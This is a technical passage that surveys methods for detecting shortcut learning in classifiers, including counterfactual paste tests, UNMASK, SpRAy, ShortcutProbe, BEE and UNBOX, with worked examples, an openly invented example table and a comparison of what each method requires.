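To test the water hypothesis, the tester takes 200 photographs of landbirds, cuts out each bird, and pastes it once onto a new land scene and once onto a water scene. The tester keeps the bird's size and position the same in both and picks the scenes at random from a fixed collection. The table gives two possible results, both invented.

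| | Labelled "waterbird" on land | Labelled "waterbird" on water | Switched to "waterbird" on water | Switched to "landbird" on water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirms the shortcut | 8 of 200 | 110 of 200 | 104 | 2 |
| Refutes it | 8 of 200 | 11 of 200 | 6 | 3 |

Only the birds whose label differs between the two scenes are evidence about the effect of water. If water had no effect, a switch would be equally likely in either direction. In the first row, 104 of 106 switches are to "waterbird", which would almost never happen by chance. Both columns use the same birds, so the scene must have caused the difference.

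In the second row, 6 of 9 switches go that way, and chance would produce a split at least this uneven about half the time. A non-significant result alone doesn't refute a shortcut, because a small experiment could miss a large effect. But the estimated effect is 1.5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −1.4 to 4.4, which rules out an effect anywhere near the 50 points seen in the birdless pictures.

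The original cluster would still be real in that case, but the classifier's response to water would not carry over to images of clearly visible birds. Before dismissing the finding, the tester should repeat the experiment with small, distant or partly hidden birds, where the bird provides less information relative to the background.

We also need the land column to avoid mistaking an effect of pasting for an effect of water. Suppose the classifier had labelled 90 of the birds "waterbird" on land and 95 on water. Comparing only the water pictures with the original photographs would have suggested that water had a large effect, when pasting caused most of the change.

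### Removing cues from text

Text is harder to edit without changing the right answer. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) notes that even minor edits can drastically alter a text's meaning. *UNMASK* deals with this in two stages. The first is a screen that uses only existing texts. For a classifier of sentence pairs, the cue might be a negation in the second sentence, which is associated with the label "contradiction". The method collects pairs that contain a negation but whose correct label is something else. It then compares the share that the classifier labels "contradiction", r₁, with the same share for pairs without a negation, r₀:

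z = (r₁ − r₀) / √( r(1 − r)(1/n₁ + 1/n₀) )

Here n₁ and n₀ are the sizes of the two groups, and r is the share for both groups combined. A large z means the classifier assigns "contradiction" too often to pairs with a negation, but the pairs may also differ in other ways.

The second stage is an intervention in which a language model rewrites each text as lightly as possible to remove the cue. A short program checks that the cue is gone, and a different language model checks that the correct label has not changed. The classifier then processes both versions. A cue counts as a shortcut if removing it lowers the probability of the associated label by more than 3 percentage points on average and a paired t-test gives p < 0.01.

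The experiments covered ten cues and two classifiers, built on the language models BERT and RoBERTa. All ten passed the screen for both classifiers, but the intervention confirmed only nine for BERT and six for RoBERTa. Removing words shared by the two sentences had the largest effect, lowering the probability of "entailment" by about 15 points. The cue most strongly associated with a label in the training data, a combination of words like "always" and "never", was not confirmed for either classifier. That result is inconclusive, because the test had only 27 pairs of texts and the average drop of 7.4 points was well above the minimum.

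A person checked 100 of the edits and found that 94 left the correct label unchanged. For the sentence pairs, the rate was 45 out of 50, counting borderline cases such as a change from "never" to "rarely" as failures. If a tenth of the edits change the correct label, even a classifier with no shortcut should change its output on those, which could lower the average probability by up to 10 points. Most of the confirmed effects were between 7 and 15 points, so faulty edits might explain some of them. The difference between the two classifiers is more convincing because both received the same edited texts. For three cues, the edits affected BERT but had little effect on RoBERTa.

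*UNMASK* also often removes several cues from a text at once, so the measured effect is an upper limit on what each cue contributes. In a separate experiment on toxic comments, all ten cues passed when removed together with others, but one, interjections, failed for BERT when removed alone.

### Separating features that always occur together

When nobody can edit a feature cleanly, new examples can still separate it from the core feature. The forum post on Spanish code and English prose, mentioned earlier, uses this cross-over design.

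| | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Code | test | training, first class |
| Prose | training, second class | test |

In the test cells, a classifier that relies on language puts Spanish prose in the first class and English code in the second, while one that relies on content does the opposite.

The post repeats this for 663 pairs drawn from 37 text features, using both ways of pairing the values, with passages generated on matched topics so that the subject does not reveal the class. For each classifier, it averages the log-odds in favour of one feature across the two test cells, where the log-odds of a probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)). It then gives each feature a single strength score, so that the difference between two features' scores predicts this average. For pairs left out of the calculation, the scores predicted the winning feature 92.4% of the time when the classifier was a fine-tuned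 small language model.

Using both test cells is important because a classifier that puts everything in the first class seems to rely on language if the tester tries only Spanish prose, and on content if they try only English code. When two features had similar strengths, about 40% of the training runs produced a classifier that gave nearly every input the same label. For the same reason, the bird experiment should also include waterbirds pasted onto land.

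Classifiers tended to rely on features that run through a whole passage, such as its language, over subtler ones, such as whether it contains a lie. If a cluster shares several features, the more pervasive ones may be worth testing first. But reversing the pairing sometimes changed which feature the classifier relied on. The author puts the chance that the overall account is correct at around 80%, but thinks at least one of the post's conclusions is probably wrong.

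### Passing altered images to other classifiers

The experiments so far test whether changing a suspected feature changes the label. In *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment*, Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari (2023) instead alter an image until the label changes, then check which features changed with it.

Their method uses an autoencoder to turn the image into a vector z, then moves the vector in the direction that most quickly lowers the classifier's output f:

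z′ = z − λ ∂f/∂z

The step size λ grows until the output has fallen by 0.6 or starts to rise again. The autoencoder turns z′ back into an image, and a second classifier g, trained to recognise a possible shortcut, processes the reconstructions before and after the change. The relative change is

(g after − g before) / (f after − f before)

A value near 1 means the second classifier's output fell as much as the first's, and a value near 0 means the second's output hardly changed. Both images are reconstructions, so flaws that the autoencoder adds to every image largely cancel out.

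To test the method, Cohen and colleagues built a smile classifier with a known fault by adding 0.3 times the output of an arched-eyebrows classifier. In their example image, the relative change for eyebrows rose from 0.01 to 0.97. They then applied the method to three Waterbirds classifiers, using a second classifier that recognises water. AUC measures how well a classifier separates the two kinds of bird, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

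| Waterbird classifier | Relative change for water | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| Trained to reduce the worst group's errors (GroupDRO) | 0.25 | 0.92 |
| Trained again with extra weight on its errors (JTT) | 0.42 | 0.65 |

The ranking agrees with the accuracy figures, but a much better classifier scored 0.25, so the scale has no obvious cut-off. This may be partly because the autoencoder had difficulty altering the birds. It may also be unable to alter some features at all, in which case the method would miss shortcuts that depend on them.

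The second classifier can have shortcuts too. If a "water" classifier really responds to blue, a high relative change shows only that both classifiers respond to blue. Cohen and colleagues suggest using several classifiers for the same concept, each trained on different data. The method is useful for checking a name the tester already has in mind for a flagged cluster, but it requires access to the classifier's gradients.

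### Judging whether the feature belongs to the class

An intervention can show that a classifier uses a feature, but not that the feature is a shortcut, because every core feature would pass the same test. For example, a duck's bill is a core feature, and replacing it with a sparrow's should change the label.

The toxic-comment experiment in *UNMASK* shows how easy it is to confuse the two. Its list of spurious features includes words for religious and ethnic groups, and removing them lowered the probability of "toxic" by more than 40 points. Mentioning a religion does not make a comment toxic, so these words are reasonable examples of shortcuts. The list also includes insults such as "idiot" and "stupid", which had the largest effect, at about 67 points. Insults are arguably part of what makes a comment toxic, and a classifier that ignored them would be worse at its task.

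A practical way to decide whether a feature is a shortcut is to ask people to label the edited inputs. They should see each version separately and not know which feature is under test. If a doctor gives a lesion the same diagnosis with and without a black frame but the classifier does not, the frame is a shortcut. If people change their answers as often as the classifier does, the feature is probably part of the class, or the edit changed more than the tester intended. But people also rely on context, and may call a blurred bird on a lake a duck. The original bird's species is a better standard if it was recorded.

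## How the test compares with other ways of finding shortcuts

Methods for finding shortcuts differ in the evidence that first leads someone to suspect one. This test uses the labels a classifier gives to unrelated inputs. Other methods use explanations of individual predictions, mistakes on labelled pictures, the classifier's weights, or a search with generated pictures. Confirming the shortcut takes much the same work whichever method is used.

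### Clustering heatmaps

Spectral Relevance Analysis, or SpRAy, is the method that revealed a classifier's use of photographers' watermarks to detect horses. It needs pictures that show the classes and full access to the network. It groups them by how the classifier reached its score:

1. For each picture, calculate a heatmap that shows how much each pixel, or each unit of an internal layer, contributed to the score.
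2. Group the heatmaps of one class by spectral clustering.
3. Look at each cluster and decide whether the classifier used a legitimate feature there.

The heatmaps usually come from layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the score and passes it backwards through the network. If neuron i supplied the amount z_ij of neuron j's input, it receives this part of j's relevance R_j:

R_j × z_ij / Σ_m z_mj

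For example, if a neuron with a relevance of 10 received 3 units of input from one neuron and 1 from another, it passes 7.5 back to the first and 2.5 to the second. Each neuron passes back all of its relevance, so the values of all the pixels add up to the score.

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* illustrates the method with handwritten digits. Half of the zeros were red and all other digits were white. The heatmaps of the zeros formed two clusters, one where the network had used colour and one where it had used shape. A table of labels could not show this difference, because every picture in both clusters is of a zero.

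The study then tested SpRAy under harder conditions. Most of its datasets had only 1,000 pictures in two classes. In the symmetric version of each, a suspected feature matched the class in 98% of the pictures, which left ten exceptions per class. In the asymmetric version, the feature was evenly split in one class and had ten exceptions in the other. The table shows where SpRAy produced clusters good enough to label all the pictures by the feature.

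| Pictures | Feature | Versions with usable clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic squares | brightness of the background | 2 of 2 |
| Smiling and other faces | boldness of an added watermark | 1 of 2 |
| Tissue samples | colour cast from the hospital's equipment | 1 of 2 |
| Blond and other hair | gender | 0 of 2 |
| Ovarian follicles | size of the follicle | 1 of 1 |

Even "usable" clusters could be poor. Among the faces that were not smiling, SpRAy put 30 in the group with a bold watermark, but only six of them belonged there, and it left out four others that did.

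These failures matter for the clustering test too. K-means, hierarchical clustering and two density-based algorithms almost never recovered the feature, possibly because the groups differed so much in size. The researchers had to plot the heatmaps on two-dimensional maps and draw the clusters by hand. They knew which feature they were looking for and doubt that someone who didn't could have repeated the result. A tester who clusters birdless photographs can collect more of them, so rare groups can grow beyond ten pictures. But the tester doesn't know which groups matter, which is another reason to look at a map of the embeddings.

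Sometimes SpRAy separated the pictures by features other than the colour cast and gender. In the tissue samples, it found a black bar that covered part of some images, all of them in one class. In the pictures of hair, it often grouped people by background colour. The researchers counted these results as failures because they had planned to recover the colour cast and gender. The other features could equally be shortcuts that nobody had planted, but the researchers had no labels for them and did not check.

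The study mainly compares methods for repairing a classifier, and SpRAy is the only detection method in it. Four of the repair methods need labels for the suspected feature, either on every picture or on a sample of them. The researchers ran these four with the true labels and again with SpRAy's. The table shows mean accuracy over the four combinations of class and feature, averaged over the five datasets for which SpRAy gave complete labels.

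| Repair method | True feature labels | SpRAy's labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.7% | 63.7% |
| Retraining the final layer on balanced data | 69.6% | 65.7% |
| Training to reduce the worst group's errors | 71.0% | 70.2% |
| Removing the feature's direction from the embedding (P-ClArC) | 77.6% | 74.3% |
| Penalising sensitivity to that direction (RR-ClArC) | 79.1% | 75.8% |
| Adding altered pictures judged by a teacher (CFKD) | 85.0% | not needed |

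Using SpRAy's labels instead of the true ones lowered performance by between one and four percentage points on average. That understates the effect of imperfect detection, because the average leaves out the datasets where SpRAy failed. The individual results were also erratic. In five of the twenty comparisons, the repair worked better with SpRAy's labels than with the true ones, probably because most validation sets had only two pictures from each rare group.

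The method in the last row both finds and repairs shortcuts. It alters each picture until the classifier changes its label, then asks a teacher whether the true class has changed. If a face still isn't smiling but the classifier now labels it as smiling, the alteration shows what the classifier relied on. In the experiments, a network trained on balanced data stood in for a human expert as the teacher. The 85% therefore depends on an expert who rarely makes mistakes. On one version of the tissue samples, the method brought no improvement.

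### Clusters and mistakes on labelled pictures

Kuhn, Sadiya and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Unsupervised Shortcut Learning Detection and Mitigation in Transformers*, come closer to the clustering test, because they cluster a classifier's own embeddings. Their classifiers are vision transformers, which divide a picture into small square patches and compute an embedding for each one. The method runs on pictures of the classes that the network did not see in training:

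1. Average the patch embeddings of each picture, reduce them to 50 dimensions and divide the pictures into two clusters with k-means.
2. Take the 20 pictures nearest the centre of each cluster and find the 200 patches that differ most from those in the other cluster.
3. Have a model that handles both images and text describe these patches, and have a language model summarise the descriptions.
4. Choose the cluster that reflects a shortcut, either by reading the summaries or with a score.

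The score is

h + e^(−B_main) + (1 − e^(−B_other))

where h measures how far the clusters consist of a single true class. B_main and B_other are Brier scores, which average the squared difference between the predicted probability and the right answer (0 or 1). B_main covers the cluster's most common class and B_other covers the rest.

Suppose a classifier gives every picture in a water cluster a 95% probability of "waterbird". The Brier score is 0.05², or 0.0025, for the waterbirds and 0.95², or about 0.90, for the landbirds. The last term of the score is then 0.59. If the classifier recognised the landbirds just as confidently, the last term would be almost zero. The other two terms would be high for any class that the classifier recognises well, so the last term contributes most to distinguishing a shortcut from ordinary success. Calculating it requires correctly labelled pictures of landbirds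 on water, the counterexamples that many datasets lack. The score also doesn't work on photographs without birds, because they have no true class.

Kuhn and colleagues tested the method on three datasets with strong shortcuts. After finding the suspicious patches, they removed similar ones from new pictures and retrained the final layer. The table shows the accuracy in the worst group before and after these changes, and how often the method removed at least one patch from pictures with the shortcut and from pictures without it.

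| Pictures | Shortcut | Worst group before | Worst group after | Patches removed, with shortcut | Patches removed, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | coloured bandages | 51.7% | 74.7% | 89.6% | 5.0% |
| Knee X-rays | hospital tags | 37.3% | 81.7% | 100% | 0% |
| Cartons and storage chests | Chinese characters | 69.0% | 87.0% | 86.0% | 8.5% |

The procedure took at most about two minutes on a laptop. Each of the three shortcuts occupies a few patches and looks unlike its surroundings. A colour cast would be harder to find because it affects every patch, and removing them all would leave no picture.

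The researchers also asked 50 people to identify the shortcut from the language models' summaries, without seeing any pictures. They were right 91.2% of the time on average, compared with 51.3% for guessing. The researchers had checked beforehand that the correct feature was among the options, so this shows only that people can recognise a correct description when they are given one. The language models also proposed shortcuts for clusters that had none, such as a reliance on skin texture. A plausible description is therefore not evidence that a cluster reflects a shortcut, and the same caution applies to captions of photographs without birds.

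The results on pictures of celebrities were less clear. The expected shortcut was gender, but the patches showed clothing colours, jewellery and neckties. Kuhn and colleagues left Waterbirds out of their main experiments because their transformer already had a worst-group accuracy of over 90% on that dataset. A clustering test on that network might correctly find little sign of a shortcut, although other networks learn a strong one from the same dataset.

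*ShortcutProbe* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) starts from the classifier's mistakes. Its "probe set" consists of labelled pictures of the classes, held out from training, rather than unrelated inputs. Suppose a classifier labels both a duck on a lake and a sparrow beside a lake "waterbird". The two birds belong to different classes, so whatever their embeddings have in common may be the shortcut.

To find the common part, the method learns a matrix A with K columns and projects each embedding z onto the space they span:

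s = A(AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀz

The method adjusts A until the final layer gives s the same label it gave z, for both correctly and wrongly labelled pictures, while keeping s close to z. If the embeddings have 2,048 entries and A has ten columns, the method learns only about 20,000 numbers in this step. It then retrains the final layer so that s no longer predicts the right label but the whole embedding still does.

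The definition can count s as a shortcut even when the classifier relies entirely on the birds' bills. If the columns of A include the weight lists w_k of all the labels, the projection leaves every score unchanged, so each picture keeps its label and s qualifies. Whether the method isolates the water therefore depends on the mistakes in the data and on the choice of K. Zheng and colleagues note that too large a K may bring in irrelevant information, and they tune it for each dataset. They measure success by how robust the retrained classifier is, which doesn't require anyone to name the feature. That suits a developer who wants a better classifier, but an auditor gets only directions in the embedding space, which someone would still have to interpret.

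### Reading the weights

A method that depends on mistakes finds nothing if the labelled data contain no counterexamples. BEE, the method in *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*, avoids this by comparing the classifier's weights with words. It requires a network such as CLIP, which places images and text in the same embedding space, and a labelled training set:

1. Caption the training pictures, extract short phrases from the captions and discard those related to any class.
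2. Add a final layer whose weight list for each label starts as the embedding of the label's name, then train that layer.
3. Score each remaining phrase for each label.
4. Keep the phrases above a cut-off, which the method places where the curve of ranked scores bends most sharply.

If c is the embedding of a phrase, its score for label k is

w_k · c − min_j (w_j · c)

Suppose "lake" has a similarity of 0.30 to the trained weights for "waterbird" and 0.10 to those for "landbird". Subtracting the lower value from both gives "lake" a score of 0.20 for "waterbird" and 0 for "landbird". This removes the similarity that a phrase has to every label.

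The reasoning is that training moves the weights away from the label's name and towards anything that helps predict the label, including lakes. But the score uses only the final weights, not how far they moved, so a phrase that CLIP already placed close to the label's name could score highly even if training did not make it more important.

The most striking results come from a CLIP classifier trained on ImageNet. BEE linked firemen to "fire truck", so the researchers generated 1,000 pictures of peafowl alone and 1,000 of peafowl with firemen. The classifier recognised the peafowl in all of the pictures without firemen but in only 5.3% of those with firemen, and it labelled 93.4% of the pictures with firemen "fire truck". When pictures of Mexican hairless dogs also showed a man reading a newspaper, the share of dogs it recognised fell from 47.5% to 0.9%, and it labelled 36.6% of those pictures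 "crossword".

These pictures are also unrelated inputs for the labels "fire truck" and "crossword". Changing the prompt altered the whole scene, so some of the peafowl may have been small or partly hidden, and a generator asked for firemen might occasionally draw part of a truck. Neither seems likely to explain a rise from 0% to 93.4%. The clustering test would reveal this link only if the probe set included enough firefighters without trucks, whereas BEE found it in the weights.

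BEE's paper includes a small comparison with other detection methods. It adds each method's phrases to the text prompts of a CLIP model not trained on Waterbirds, then measures accuracy in the worst group. Accuracy was 35.2% with plain prompts and 50.3% with BEE's phrases. It was only slightly lower, at 48.1%, with phrases from B2T, which looks for keywords in a classifier's mistakes. The comparison measures how useful the phrases are in a prompt, not whether a trained classifier relies on them.

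The method can find only features that the captions mention. It also doesn't work on the weights of an ordinary ResNet-50, because that network's embedding space contains no text. The paper reports that shortcuts found with BEE carried over to other networks, so someone with the training data could still use the method to list possible shortcuts and test each one on the classifier in question.

### Searching with generated pictures

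UNBOX, the method of Carnemolla and colleagues, needs neither data nor weights. It searches for a description of a picture to which the classifier gives a high probability of a chosen label:

1. Generate a picture from a short description, starting with "a picture of a random object".
2. Record the classifier's probability for the chosen label.
3. Compare it with a moving average of earlier values, and turn the result into an instruction about how much to change the description and whether to continue in the same direction.
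4. Have two language-model agents revise the description, one by criticising it and the other by rewriting it.
5. Repeat up to 1,000 times, or until ten pictures in a row receive the label.

The method also takes the words of successful descriptions, generates a picture from each word alone and keeps the five with the highest probabilities. This step resembles the clustering test. If a picture generated from "water" alone gets a high probability of "snorkel", there is probably no snorkel in it to explain the result.

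On networks trained on ImageNet, the search found that water, waves and sea animals triggered "snorkel", that scenes of typing triggered "space bar" whether or not the key was visible, and that classrooms triggered "library". These are selected examples, and the paper doesn't report how often such findings are correct. It mainly measures how closely the five words match the label's name. On a ResNet-50, the similarity was 0.64, compared with 0.03 for random words and 0.77 for a method with access to weights and data. Carnemolla and colleagues point out that a low similarity can also mean the classifier relies on a shortcut, so this measure is weak evidence of how well the search detects shortcuts.

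For Waterbirds, they started from the description "a picture of a bird" and had another model describe every generated picture that the classifier labelled with confidence. The characteristic words were "water" for waterbirds and "branch" for landbirds. These match the known shortcut, but they are weaker evidence than they seem, because the image generator will tend to draw water around ducks as the description moves towards them. "Water" would then appear often even if the classifier used only the duck. Testing the classifier on photographs without birds avoids this problem.

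They then used the words to divide the training pictures into groups and retrained a classifier on them. Its worst-group accuracy was 88.6%, compared with 62.6% for ordinary training and 89.9% with the true group labels, so the words were good enough to identify the groups. But the retraining used the training data, so this result doesn't show what someone with only black-box access could achieve.

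The search needs probabilities, because a label alone shows no progress until it changes. In the experiments, the search responded to probability differences as small as 0.0001. It also works poorly when the relevant cue is hard to put into words. For "howler monkey", where many training pictures show dense foliage, revising the description barely changed the probability.

Each step took about 15 seconds on two high-end graphics processors, so the maximum of 1,000 steps takes a little over four hours per label. A classifier with 1,000 labels would take up to 174 days on the same hardware. The clustering test covers all the labels with one set of inputs, although it can miss a label that none of those inputs triggers.

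### Choosing a method

The clustering test can be compared with these methods by what each requires and what it produces, but no head-to-head results are available. The accuracy figures for the other methods can't be ranked against one another because they come from different classifiers and datasets, and most measure how well a repair worked after the shortcut had been found.

| Method | Inputs | Access to the classifier | Other tools | Output |
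|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering test | unrelated inputs | labels only, if an independent encoder supplies the embeddings | an encoder | groups of inputs with unusual label shares |
| SpRAy | pictures of the classes | all layers | none | groups of pictures with similar heatmaps |
| Kuhn and colleagues | held-out pictures of the classes, with labels for the automatic score | internal values of a transformer | an image-describing model and a language model | typical patches and descriptions of them |
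| ShortcutProbe | held-out labelled pictures, including mistakes | last-layer embeddings and final weights | none | directions in the embedding space |
| BEE | labelled training data | final weights on an embedding shared with text | a captioning model and a language model | ranked phrases for each label |
| UNBOX | none | probabilities | an image generator and language models | ranked words for each label |

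The clustering test has the clearest advantage when a tester has no pictures of the classes and receives only labels, as a hospital might when considering an online classifier. The hospital couldn't use SpRAy, ShortcutProbe or BEE, and it couldn't use UNBOX without the classifier's probabilities. The clustering test also doesn't need counterexamples, and it can group pictures by features that a language model is unlikely to suggest, such as the camera or compression level. If the service does return probabilities, UNBOX is a useful addition for the few most important labels, since it can generate scenes missing from the probe set.

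When labelled pictures that include counterexamples are available, it is better to start with the classifier's mistakes. They show directly that a feature causes errors on the actual task, whereas a result from birdless photographs may not hold for photographs of birds. UDIS, which ranks clusters by their error rates, is designed for this situation. For text classifiers, when the training data is available, UNMASK both proposes cues and tests them by editing the text.

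If the tester has pictures of the classes but no counterexamples, and can access the network's internals, heatmaps are more informative than unrelated inputs. They can reveal that a classifier uses water even if it does so only when a bird is also present, a case the clustering test misses. For a final layer trained on CLIP embeddings, BEE is the more natural choice because it can check thousands of phrases without needing pictures of them.

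A tester with enough access can also combine methods. Phrases from BEE or UNBOX can guide the choice of probe inputs, so that the set includes enough firefighters or scenes of typing to form clusters. The labels the classifier gives those inputs then provide a separate check on the phrases, because real photographs don't depend on a generator's biases or on how close two phrases are in an embedding space.
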